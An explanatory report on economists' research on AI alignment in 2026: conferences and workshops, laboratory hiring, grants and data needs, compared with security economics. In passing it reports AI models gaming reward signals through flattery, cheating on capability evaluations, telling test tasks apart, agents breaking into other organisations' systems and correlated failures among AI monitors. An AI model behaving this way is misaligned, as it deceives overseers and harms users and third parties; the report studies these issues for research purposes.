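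Shumiao Ouyang, Hayong Yun and Xingjian Zheng tested 50 language models on economic decisions involving risk. Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made the models more cautious, including in their economic forecasts. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its risk-taking, and prompts did not remove the effect. Developers could use this result directly as a rough estimate of a safety measure's side effect. But the result depends on models having stable attitudes to risk. Ouyang's group reports that they do, but some of the research that Hadfield and Koh describe contradicts this, and the disagreement needs settling before anyone relies on the estimate.

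The other two papers don't meet the rule, although one is useful to people who do alignment work. Four researchers at Penn State compared people and language models in games that reward players for choosing the same action or different ones. The models tended to choose alike from the start. They were extremely good at matching one another, but worse than people at choosing differently when the game rewarded it. This is a concern for a developer who hopes that several AI monitors will make independent mistakes. The first of the four papers is about labour markets, and looks at firms that all screen job applicants with the same algorithm.

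### Three papers in 290

The Penn State group's paper also appeared three weeks later at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), in Rome from 6 to 10 July. SIGecom, the economics group of the Association for Computing Machinery, runs the conference, and 2026 was EC's 27th year. The organisers accepted 290 of the 1,115 papers submitted, according to Northwestern Computer Science (2026).

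About 1% of the papers in SIGecom's *EC 2026 Accepted Papers* (2026), three in all, meet the rule. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* and Dworczak and Smolin's *Robust Trust* are the models of a possibly misaligned adviser. The third, Shanfeng Hu's "Contracting for Unobservable AI Safety", appears to be about what a developer does when nobody can see its safety work.

No paper appears to be about a race between AI developers. Two papers were about contests in general, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize, so some attendees had the tools to study such a race.

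| EC 2026 | Number | Meet the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 290 | 3 | 1% |
| Accepted papers, with two borderline cases | 290 | 5 | 2% |
| Posters in the main sessions | 63 | 3 | 5% |

The first borderline case is "Robust Technology Regulation", by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo. Its title doesn't mention AI, but Koh also wrote the racing model with Fudenberg. The second is "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models". If pricing software keeps prices high, that is a failure of alignment if the seller wanted to compete honestly, but the seller may want high prices, in which case the harm to customers is an externality.

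Counting titles misses some papers. *Robust Trust* doesn't mention AI in its title and is counted only because its content is clearly relevant. Even if five more papers were missed this way, the total would be only 10 in 290, or about 3%.

The alignment papers were also hard to find at the conference. SIGecom's *Main Technical Program* (2026) listed four sessions called "LLMs & Economics of AI", with 16 papers on subjects such as automation, the loss of human skills, and the use of language models to simulate people. None of the three alignment papers was in these sessions. The organisers grouped two of the alignment papers by method, with *Robust Trust* in a session on mechanism design and *Friend or Foe* in one on decision theory, which makes sense for a conference about methods. The June version of the timetable did not include the third, Hu's paper, so he may not have presented it.

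Three of the posters in SIGecom's *Poster Sessions* (2026) come a little closer to alignment. One, by four Harvard researchers, is about fine-tuning a model with feedback from people whose incentives differ from the developer's. Another, by Eric Yachbes and Tardos, is about guarantees of alignment when an AI system chooses what to tell its user. The third compares how people and AI systems decide who should get a kidney. Posters often show newer work, so their higher share could mean that interest is rising, but three posters can't establish a trend. Stuart Russell, who organised the earlier "AI Economic Futures" workshops, co-wrote another poster, on communication between collaborators.

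### An afternoon in Rome

EC also hosted a workshop called "Incentive-Based AI Alignment" on 6 July, the day before the main sessions. Three of its four organisers, Nicole Immorlica of Yale and Microsoft Research, Eden Saig of Caltech and Inbal Talgam-Cohen of Tel Aviv University, are computer scientists who work on economic problems. The fourth was Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics, who co-wrote *Robust Trust*. The organisers planned plenary talks, short talks, posters and a discussion of where research should go next.

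Anyone could submit a working paper or recently published work until 2 June, and the organisers promised an answer a week later. WEIS took about five weeks that year. A week is long enough to decide whether a paper belongs at a workshop but too short for thorough refereeing, so the schedule suits recruiting newcomers better than setting standards.

The organisers' topics fell into three groups. The first was why misaligned incentives arise, including hidden information and the economic role of AI evaluation. The second was how markets fail when AI systems are misaligned, including through moral hazard, collusion and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many firms rely on the same system and so make the same mistakes. The third was remedies, such as contracts, monitoring, bargaining and incentives for AI systems to argue honestly when two of them debate before a judge.

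These topics fit the contract theory of misaligned systems much better than the economics of careless developers. The organisers welcomed other subjects but did not list racing, liability, insurance or regulation. An economist with a model like Gan's, in which laboratories race one another, would have had to guess whether the organisers wanted it. The Rome workshop was therefore weakest on subjects such as liability and insurance, which WEIS has long covered for computer security.

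The workshop almost certainly took place. In the month of the conference, Northwestern Computer Science listed a panel discussion there called "Alignment and Incentives: The Road Ahead", with Liang, Smolin and Brendan Lucier of Microsoft Research as panellists. Nobody appears to have published the plenary speakers' names, the attendance or an account of what people said.

Nobody appears to have announced a second one either. EC has no permanent workshops of this kind. SIGecom's *Workshops & Tutorials* (2026) invited proposals for that year's conference by 23 March, so the organisers would presumably have to apply again for 2027. Workshops can still recur. The one on "New Directions in Social Choice", which ran at the same time in 2026, was the third of its name.

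The same few people keep appearing. Liang gave a keynote at Cornell, spoke on the Rome panel, co-wrote one of the three alignment papers and, on the last day of EC, gave a plenary talk called "What Can Economic Theory Say About AI?". Smolin organised the workshop, sat on its panel and co-wrote another of the three papers. WEIS also began with a few people who each did several jobs, but a subject that depends on four or five researchers can disappear from the programme if two of them change topics.

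### When users want different things

Another group of theorists came to alignment through social choice, the study of how to combine many people's conflicting preferences into one decision, as in voting. Developers face that problem whenever they train a model on ratings from people who disagree.

Suppose that raters compare a blunt answer, a gentle answer and a refusal. A third of them rank blunt first, then gentle, then refusal. Another third rank gentle first, then refusal, then blunt. The rest rank refusal first, then blunt, then gentle. Two-thirds then prefer blunt to gentle, two-thirds gentle to refusal, and two-thirds refusal to blunt. A reward that gives each answer a single score can't match all three majorities, because blunt would have to score higher than gentle, gentle higher than refusal, and refusal higher than blunt. Someone has to choose which majority to overrule, and voting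 theorists have long compared rules for doing so.

Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised a one-day workshop on the subject in Paris on 26 February 2026, during a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Anyone could submit a full paper or an extended abstract. *Call for Submissions* (Holliday 2025) listed topics including ways to learn from many people's feedback, democratic influence over AI systems, and corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction. The list ended with "other approaches to AI ethics and safety based on economic theory", so a paper on contracts or AI races would have been eligible. Most of the topics, though, concerned whose wishes an AI system should follow, and alignment in the sense of getting a system to reliably follow anyone's wishes came further down the list.

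The third "New Directions in Social Choice" workshop, organised by Paul Gölz and Dominik Peters, also had an open call, which listed the overlap with AI among several new directions. EC'26 scheduled it for the same afternoon as the alignment workshop, so anyone interested in both had to choose. The machine-learning researchers who attend the alignment field's own series were in Seoul that day, so a small audience was split three ways.

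Machine-learning researchers have also invited economists to their meetings. Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues organised the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* at a large machine-learning conference in July 2025, and named economics, cognitive science and behavioural psychology as fields they wanted represented. The workshop had a narrower subject, how people give feedback and how to model it. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings was a problem of this kind, and economists who study why people's choices differ from their interests can contribute to solving it.

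A workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025 covered economics, culture and governance after AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The organisers timed it to overlap with the first day of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. Entry was free, but people had to apply for an invitation. The organisers assumed that people would be able to control or align advanced AI, and asked what should happen next, such as how to share the wealth if machines did almost all the work. One planned talk, by Deger Turan of the forecasting site Metaculus, was about gradual loss of control, but an economist could still have spent the whole day there without hearing why an AI system might disobey its developer.

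### Beside WEIS

An alignment paper would not have had an obvious place at WEIS itself. The 2026 *Call for Papers* lists topics under four headings: cyber risk management, privacy, cybercrime and cybersecurity policy. None of them mentions alignment or AI. The organisers said that the list was not complete, so an author could still have submitted an alignment paper, perhaps by presenting a misaligned system as a security risk. They also asked authors to write for readers outside their own field, which none of the other calls did.

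| Meeting | Who can get in | Size | How often | Work on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEIS, June 2026 | Open call | About 21 papers in two days | Yearly since 2002 | Not among the listed topics |
| NBER workshop on transformative AI, September 2025 | Papers chosen by the organisers | Sixteen studies in the resulting book | Part of a longer series on AI | None of nine linked papers |
| Econometric Society meeting, June 2026 | Open call, with a track for each field | Probably several hundred submissions | Recurring | At least two papers |
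| EC, July 2026 | Open call | 290 papers in five days | Yearly, 27th in 2026 | Three papers and three posters |
| Incentive-Based AI Alignment, July 2026 | Open call | One afternoon | Once so far | The whole programme |
| Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, February 2026 | Open call | One day | Occasional | Much of it, mostly on whose wishes to follow |
| Post-AGI workshop, December 2025 | By application | One day | At least the second | Mostly set aside by assumption |

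The Rome workshop comes closest to the first WEIS, in 2002. It had an open call, organisers from both fields and a subject that is not the main focus of any other meeting. Like the first WEIS, it also had a short deadline and welcomed unfinished papers. But strangers had two days at WEIS to become collaborators. The Rome workshop fits several plenary talks into an afternoon, which leaves most authors a few minutes or a poster.

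It also drew on a narrower range of people than the first WEIS, which included accountants and company staff. The Rome organisers were all theorists, and the conference that hosted them focuses on theory. It is easy to find someone there who can check a proof about contracts, but hard to find a lawyer who knows how courts treat software or an engineer who has seen a reward signal go wrong. Lucier, the one panellist from a company, works in a research division whose staff publish much as academics do. Nobody on the panel came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which employ such engineers and hold most of the useful data.

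## What do AI laboratories and safety organisations employ economists to do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all recruited economists since 2024, mostly to study how AI affects the rest of the economy. An economist at a laboratory or a safety organisation may measure AI's effects on work and growth, forecast how capable AI systems will become, or help shape how developers train and oversee them. The table groups seven economists by the task that their employer or a news report describes.

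| Economist | Employer | Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnie Chatterji | OpenAI | Leads research on AI's economic effects | Work and growth |
| Alex Martin Richmond | OpenAI | Studies the labour market | Work and growth |
| Anton Korinek | Anthropic | Studies how transformative AI could change economic activity | Work and growth |
| Alex Imas | Google DeepMind | Studies labour, wealth and markets | Work and growth |
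| Tom Cunningham | METR | Measures and forecasts what AI systems can do | Forecasting |
| Zoë Hitzig | Anthropic | Connects economic research to model training | Training |
| Charles Jones | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |

The list is certainly incomplete. An economist who designs reward signals may have a title such as "research scientist" and never appear in a press release, so the table probably understates the third kind of work.

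### Jobs, firms and growth

OpenAI named Chatterji its first chief economist in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He still held the post in August 2026, when he was due to interview Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University about teachers in Sierra Leone who use a chatbot on WhatsApp (OpenAI, *AI and the Next Development Leap*, 2026). Richmond came from a labour-market research institute and studies how AI will change work (OpenAI, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*, 2026).

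OpenAI's recruitment follows the same pattern. *Economist*, a job advertisement, offers $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity to someone with a doctorate and a few years' experience. The preferred specialities are measuring AI's economic impact, macroeconomics and the labour market. None of these concerns how AI systems behave, so a contract theorist would have to rely on some other skill when applying. *The “How” and “Why”*, by OpenAI's economics team, describes a slightly wider range of work. The team studies workers and firms, but also how AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, and who ends up with economic power.

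Google DeepMind advertised in January 2026 for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London to lead work on how economies could function after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). In May, Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) identified Imas as DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics. That report relies on social media posts, and it isn't clear whether this is the January job under a new title.

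Outside the companies, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British policy research organisation, has also employed people to work on the economics of AI. One of them, Sam Manning, has mostly studied how AI affects workers. The British government has put alignment and the economics of AI in separate institutions. UK AISI funds research on alignment, while a new AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, will build the data infrastructure for studying AI's economic effects, according to the MIT Stone Center.

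### Forecasting how fast AI will improve

Cunningham has a doctorate from the London School of Economics, taught in Stockholm, and worked at Facebook and Twitter before joining OpenAI's economics team. METR's *Tom Cunningham* lists his current subjects as evaluation methods, METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete, and models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In July 2026 he surveyed ways of comparing AI agents when their performance depends on how much is spent running them, a problem that suits economists because they are used to comparing things at equal cost.

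The same month, in a note for METR, Cunningham and his METR colleague Parker Whitfill described "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", a paper they had written with seven other economists. They explained that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to faster progress, while others reserve it for growth that needs no human help. The paper avoids using it as a technical term and examines how strong the feedback is.

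An example with invented numbers shows why the strength of this feedback matters. Suppose that a 10% improvement in a model lets a laboratory do more research, which leads to a further improvement of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each round is half the size of the last, so the acceleration dies out and the total gain ends up near 20%. But if the first 10% led to another 12%, and later rounds kept growing in the same proportion, progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it.

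Whitfill and Cunningham are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better training methods. They think shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stop the acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates very loose.

This isn't alignment research by the rule used for the conferences, but people who work on alignment need the answer. Gan, for example, had to take the 18-month takeoff in his racing model from a forecasting group's scenario. The length of that takeoff determines how much time safety researchers have.

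METR's staff also use economic reasoning to assess the companies' claims. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a note METR published in July 2026, Thomas Kwa made a much more modest claim, arguing from standard economic assumptions that the researchers' productivity had plausibly more than doubled.

### The one job tied to training

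In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute, which combines its economics team with a team that stress-tests models and another that studies how people use them. Anthropic announced that Korinek would join on leave from the University of Virginia, and that Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, would "connect our economics work to model training and development".

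Hitzig's is the only job in the table whose description mentions training, but the description could mean several things. She might help choose reward signals that a model cannot raise through flattery, which would be alignment work. Or she might help train models to do tasks that the economics team finds valuable, which would mostly improve the product. Waters (2026), in *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, repeats the description without adding detail.

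Jones has joined the Anthropic Institute too. *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, confirms that he recently went on leave from the university to do so, but doesn't describe his duties. He could continue his work on how much society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction, and colleagues at Anthropic might help him replace his guess about how effective that spending is. But he is best known for his research on growth, and Anthropic may want him for that.

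Annie Liang, who wrote the alignment paper *Friend or Foe* with Fudenberg, works part-time at OpenAI as one of three Economists in Residence. They lead their own work and advise the company's economics team, which studies AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI doesn't say what Liang works on. She also sat on the panel at the Rome alignment workshop. If she had already started at OpenAI by then, the panel had a closer link to a laboratory than her university post suggests.

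UK AISI comes closest to employing economists to work on alignment, though it mainly funds people who work elsewhere. In its research agenda, the institute asks economists for help with misaligned systems. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, but it is unclear how many are economists.

### Advisers and grants

A company can also get economists' advice without hiring them. Anthropic (2025) formed an Economic Advisory Council of eight economists in April 2025 and added two more in May. Its members include Tyler Cowen, John List and Pascual Restrepo, and they advise on labour markets, growth and "broader socioeconomic systems". The council also helps choose subjects for the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of how people use AI at work. Its remit does not cover safety spending, liability or how models behave.

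Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has more formal power over Anthropic than any of the council's members. In 2026 he joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of its board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and advise on AI's risks and its effects on society. They could therefore ask whether Anthropic spends enough on safety, which an economist is well prepared to assess. But Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, welcomed Bernanke for his judgement about AI's effects on workers and economies.

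Most of the documented money for economists to work on alignment itself has come from grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million, which averages about £450,000 per funded project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total, and Anthropic is also a funder.

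One award went to two leading economic theorists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whose earlier work UK AISI had cited in its agenda. They and their colleagues will study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what its designers give up by allowing this. They will also study "memory design", which means deciding what an AI system remembers. Developers can do this with an AI system, but employers cannot do it with a human worker. It might help with testing, since a system that cannot remember earlier tasks finds it harder to tell which tasks are tests.

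Several other awards went to researchers in neighbouring fields. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari will also join a project led by the statistician John Duchi on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford's department of management science and engineering. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller funder, gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard $233,264 for work on aligning an AI system with a group of people who may disagree.

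When UK AISI announced the Alignment Project awards, it promised to open applications for the next round in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes the fund as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The fund rejected more than 700 applicants with ideas for alignment research, presumably including some economists.

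### What a department loses, and what a workshop keeps

Hiring takes economists away from their universities, at least for a while. Stanford GSB's page *Charles I. Jones* lists him as coordinator of the school's economics group and a former co-editor of *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal. While he is away, Stanford's students have one fewer senior adviser who takes extinction risk seriously, and few departments had even one. Korinek was an organiser of the NBER workshop on transformative AI in September 2025, and six months later he worked for a laboratory. The field has only a handful of organisers, so such moves have a noticeable effect.

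Both men are on leave and may return with a much better idea of how laboratories work. Economists who work outside universities can also stay in touch with the profession. Cunningham, for example, lists six talks between mid-September and mid-December 2025, at places including Stanford, Yale, Chicago and the Bank of England. He had recently written a paper with Hitzig, Chatterji and others on how people use ChatGPT. A year later the three worked for METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The labour market for such economists therefore seems to be small, and ideas probably move around it quickly.

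A workshop lets economists keep their posts and bring their students, but it pays them nothing. An average Alignment Project grant is worth very roughly two years of an OpenAI economist's salary, and in a university it can support several people, including doctoral students. Equity widens the pay gap between companies and universities. A young economist who becomes interested in alignment at a workshop may therefore soon leave for a laboratory, and the organisers would have to decide whether to count that as a success.

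The careers of early WEIS participants give some support to the idea that a field needs people in universities. Alessandro Acquisti and Tyler Moore came to WEIS as students and became professors, and both were still chairing sessions in 2026, as was L. Jean Camp. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb were already established at Maryland. These people could keep coming back, teach the subject and send their own students.

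Others took jobs in companies. Hal Varian began working with Google in 2002, the year of the first workshop, and became Google's chief economist. Stuart Schechter, a student at the first workshop, joined Microsoft's research division. WEIS continued after Varian's move because Anderson stayed at Cambridge and a growing programme committee shared the work.

This comparison offers limited reassurance. People who stayed in universities are easier to trace through WEIS programmes, so those who left the field go uncounted. Google also wanted Varian largely for its advertising auctions, and few companies in 2002 were competing to hire security economists. An alignment workshop would start when the laboratories were already recruiting economists, and it might lose researchers like Acquisti to them before they had students of their own.

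The laboratories have also begun to work with economists who stay at their universities. Besides its Economists in Residence, OpenAI has three visiting doctoral students, from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to propose projects that use its tools and data, and by 5 August it had chosen 14 projects by 19 people, nearly all at universities. Few universities or governments could have chosen projects so quickly. But OpenAI asked for work on subjects such as jobs, productivity and inequality, and a project to test whether a promised reward changes a model's behaviour would hardly have fitted.

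The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit body behind OpenAI, plans an "Econ Lab" to study the economics of transformative AI. *Head of Econ Lab*, the foundation's advertisement for a director, offers $300,000 to $600,000 a year and lists an initial commitment of $250 million to economic work, including the lab. The director will build a field among economists who take AGI seriously and decide whether each project needs a hire, a grant, a fellowship, an adviser or commissioned research. The lab's meetings will include peer criticism, but they are for people it already funds. An open workshop would let the director meet economists who had never thought of applying.

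### Seeing inside and speaking freely

Korinek took no pay for his place on Anthropic's council, to maintain his independence as a researcher, according to Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*. In March 2026, less than a year after the council was formed, Anthropic announced that he was joining its staff. He may simply have wanted more time for the research, but the institute also offers information that an unpaid adviser might not get. Anthropic describes it as having "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promises that it will report candidly on what it learns. Economists would treat that promise like any other that the buyer cannot check, because the company decides what to publish and gains from studies that make it look careful.

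Cunningham's departure from OpenAI shows the risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reported that he left in September 2025 after growing frustrated, amid accusations that the company played down AI's negative effects in its economic research. He reportedly complained of a tension between research and advocacy. eWeek also reported that the accusations led at least two people to leave. This is a second-hand account of one side of a dispute, since eWeek was relaying a report in *WIRED*. It explains why he left OpenAI, but he doesn't appear to have published his reasons for choosing METR.

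Miles Brundage, who worked on policy rather than economics, gave similar reasons when he left OpenAI in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence and more time for issues that affect the whole industry, though he still thought OpenAI was an exciting place for many kinds of work.

METR's economists work outside the AI laboratories, which limits their access to information. Their paper on recursive self-improvement includes a "wish list" of facts they would like the laboratories to release. METR isn't entirely free to publish either, since OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. One METR researcher moved to OpenAI because he thought he could model recursive self-improvement better there. Cunningham moved in the opposite direction with the same subject in mind.

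Inside access matters more for alignment than for most economics of AI. A labour economist can survey firms or use government statistics, and can often check a laboratory's claims against them. Outsiders can also run some alignment experiments, such as changing the share of output that a published model's instructions promise it. But only OpenAI could have varied the weight on its thumbs-up signal and retrained GPT-4o. An economist who wants to study that choice therefore has a strong reason to work there. Readers have an equally strong reason to want someone outside the company who can check the findings if they embarrass it.

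## What data would the two groups need to share?

Shared data would let outside economists check some of what AI companies report about themselves. Security economists also began with very little data. Anderson recalled that only academics used the early internet, so researchers had no attacks to study and had to think of everything that could go wrong. Once criminals moved online, researchers could collect evidence of what real attackers did. AI alignment reached a similar point in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

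### An argument that needed a bug count

At WEIS in 2004, Eric Rescorla and Rahul Telang disagreed about whether people who find flaws in software should disclose them. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* set out his side as a calculation that others could check. Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw. If she discloses it, the vendor publishes a fix, but many users are slow to install it, and attackers who have read the announcement break into their machines. Say this does 100 units of damage. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, there is no damage. But if a criminal finds it, he and his friends exploit it in secret for a while, doing perhaps 25 units of damage, and once the flaw becomes public, attacks do the same 100 as before. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected damage only if the chance that a criminal will find the flaw is above 100/125, or 80%.

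Rescorla estimated this chance from public records of flaws in four operating systems. If a program were running out of flaws, people would find fewer each year, and two people would often find the same one. He could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate, which would mean that a program has so many that a criminal is unlikely to find one that someone else has found. This seriously challenged people who spent their time looking for flaws, because he had made his assumptions favour disclosure where he could. But he left out the possibility that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, because he knew of no good data on it.

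Anderson's student Andy Ozment replied the next year in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), which listed the faults of the database that Rescorla had used. The database omitted many older flaws, its dates could be wrong by months, and it did not show how many people had been looking for flaws. Ozment instead worked out when each flaw had entered OpenBSD, a free operating system. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data, and both implied that the flaws were running out, though he warned that other models might fit without implying this. He also found that more than one person had independently discovered 14 flaws in Microsoft's products, about 8% of those he checked.

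The 8% is probably an undercount, since criminals don't report what they find. Still, it is far below Rescorla's 80% threshold, which would be 50% even if secret attacks did as much damage as public ones. The case for disclosure therefore rests mostly on Telang's point that it makes vendors fix their software. Ozment cites early evidence that immediate disclosure has this effect but also increases attacks. In 2008, Telang and two colleagues published *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, on the best deadline to give a vendor before disclosure.

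More data changed the answer again. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), followed 140 flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years. The rate at which people reported old flaws fell, but later and more slowly than Ozment had predicted. Half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years, close to Rescorla's more optimistic estimate of about 2.5. So the two sides roughly agreed on how long flaws last, but still disagreed about what to do. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had looked, so some of the decline may mean that fewer people were searching. As late as 2017, the Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* found little academic work on how often people rediscover flaws.

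Ozment could answer Rescorla within a year because OpenBSD publishes every change to its code, but nobody outside a leading AI laboratory can look up what changed between two versions of its model, or when.

### Figures that firms would rather not give

Economists who study security have also depended on figures that firms preferred to hide. At WEIS in 2005, Rainer Böhme asked why insurers were not selling the billions of dollars of cyber-insurance that optimists had predicted. A single attack may have been able to hit too many customers at once, or the industry may have exaggerated the risk. Anderson later thought that breach-disclosure laws had helped the market. A company that loses the personal data of five million customers has to write to all of them, and the cost is large enough to interest insurers. Moore agrees that cyber-insurance became prominent only after those laws.

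The laws also gave economists events and dates to study. Moore cites 16 studies of how a firm's share price changes when it announces a breach or similar attack, and all but one found a small fall. But firms can still hide attacks that the laws don't cover, and some would rather pay for the damage themselves than risk their reputation by making an insurance claim.

The best-known estimate of the costs of online crime, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, brought together eight people with different data. Stefan Savage had tracked the marketing of fake Viagra, Michel van Eeten had compared infections among the customers of different internet providers, and Böhme had collected data on insurance and stock scams. In 2011 Detica, a security company owned by the arms manufacturer BAE, had claimed in a marketing brochure that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion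 a year. The Cabinet Office endorsed the figure, but it was widely derided, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser asked for a more defensible one.

Their most striking example was Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its operators about $3.5 million. The world spent about $1 billion fighting spam, so Rustock's share was about $330 million, or nearly $100 for every dollar its operators earned. Anderson concluded that governments should spend more on arresting the few gangs responsible. Britain had set aside an extra £650 million for cybersecurity between 2011 and 2015, and only £20 million of it went to the police.

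The ratio is very uncertain. An abstract of the study, also called *Measuring the cost of cybercrime*, gives the operators' income as $2.7 million, which makes the ratio about 120. MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016) cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that spam costs $20 billion a year, which would make it about 1,900. The ratio is also an average, so arresting the gang would not have saved $330 million. Email providers would still have needed to filter everyone else's spam. Michael Levi, one of the eight, wrote that the ministry had wanted a relatively "quick and dirty" calculation. The group also declined to add its figures into a total, because the range would have been too wide to be useful. But even the lowest ratio shows that other people bore nearly all the cost, which was what mattered for policy.

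### What exists for AI in 2026

Economists have a lot of data on AI, but most of it is about AI's effects on the economy. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, sorts it into five kinds: what AI systems can do, how much they raise productivity, who has adopted them, what people use them for, and what happens to hiring and wages. None of the five covers how often systems fail or how much care their developers take. Cunningham also warns that collecting data without a theory is hard, and compares it to gathering samples of Covid-19 without asking how epidemics spread.

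METR's *time horizons* come closest to measuring a quantity that the racing models need, the leader's advantage over its rivals. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An economist could use time horizons to check whether laboratories take less care when the leader's advantage shrinks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the gap between the two models equals about seven weeks of progress.

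Small errors matter a lot here. In March 2026 METR made a correction that cut recent models' values by up to 20%. If it had cut the value for one of the two models by 20% and left the other unchanged, the gap would have changed by about four weeks. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have passed that point. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, so a model that cheats more can also look more capable. An economist might then find that more capable models behave worse, even though the link came partly from the measurement. Even perfect measurements would not show that a shrinking lead makes laboratories careless, because something else, such as a shortage of money, could cause both.

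Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of laboratories' staff, revenue and computing power, and an index of their models' capabilities. An economist could use such data to ask whether a laboratory short of computing power can make up for it with more researchers. The answer would help predict what extra money for safety research would achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question for AI research in general, using their own dataset on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The results were inconclusive. Four companies are a small sample, and a company's total staff is a poor measure of how many researchers it has.

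Whether AI progress can keep accelerating may depend on a figure that laboratories keep private, the gain in research productivity from better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that progress could keep accelerating without extra people or computing power only if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9%, based on a fourfold improvement that Anthropic's engineers reported and that probably overstates the truth. So they think AI has not reached the threshold.

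However, they assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and they also list a newer estimate of ten times. If that estimate were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would be about 7%, and the 9% would be above it. Better data on how much computing power recent models needed would narrow the range. The laboratories also don't publish how they divide their research spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models as internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months, but an economist also needs the starting share, because a hundredfold rise could take it from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

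The Anthropic Economic Index, which records the work tasks people bring to Claude, may be most useful to alignment researchers as a denominator for error rates. Ten harmful answers about medicine would be alarming among 1,000 medical conversations but much less so among 10 million. Economists could also use the index to study which occupations would suffer most if a flawed update reached everyone at once. But it covers only one company's users, who presumably choose Claude for tasks it does well, so differences in error rates between occupations would partly reflect differences in who uses Claude in each. The index also doesn't show whether people acted on a wrong answer or whom it harmed.

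Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which rely heavily on news reports, could show whether harm tends to fall on a system's users or on other people. But these collections have the same faults that Ozment found in Rescorla's data: they miss unreported incidents, they may give the date of the news report instead of the incident, and nobody knows how hard people were looking. If journalists pay more attention to AI next year, the number of recorded incidents could rise even if the systems become safer.

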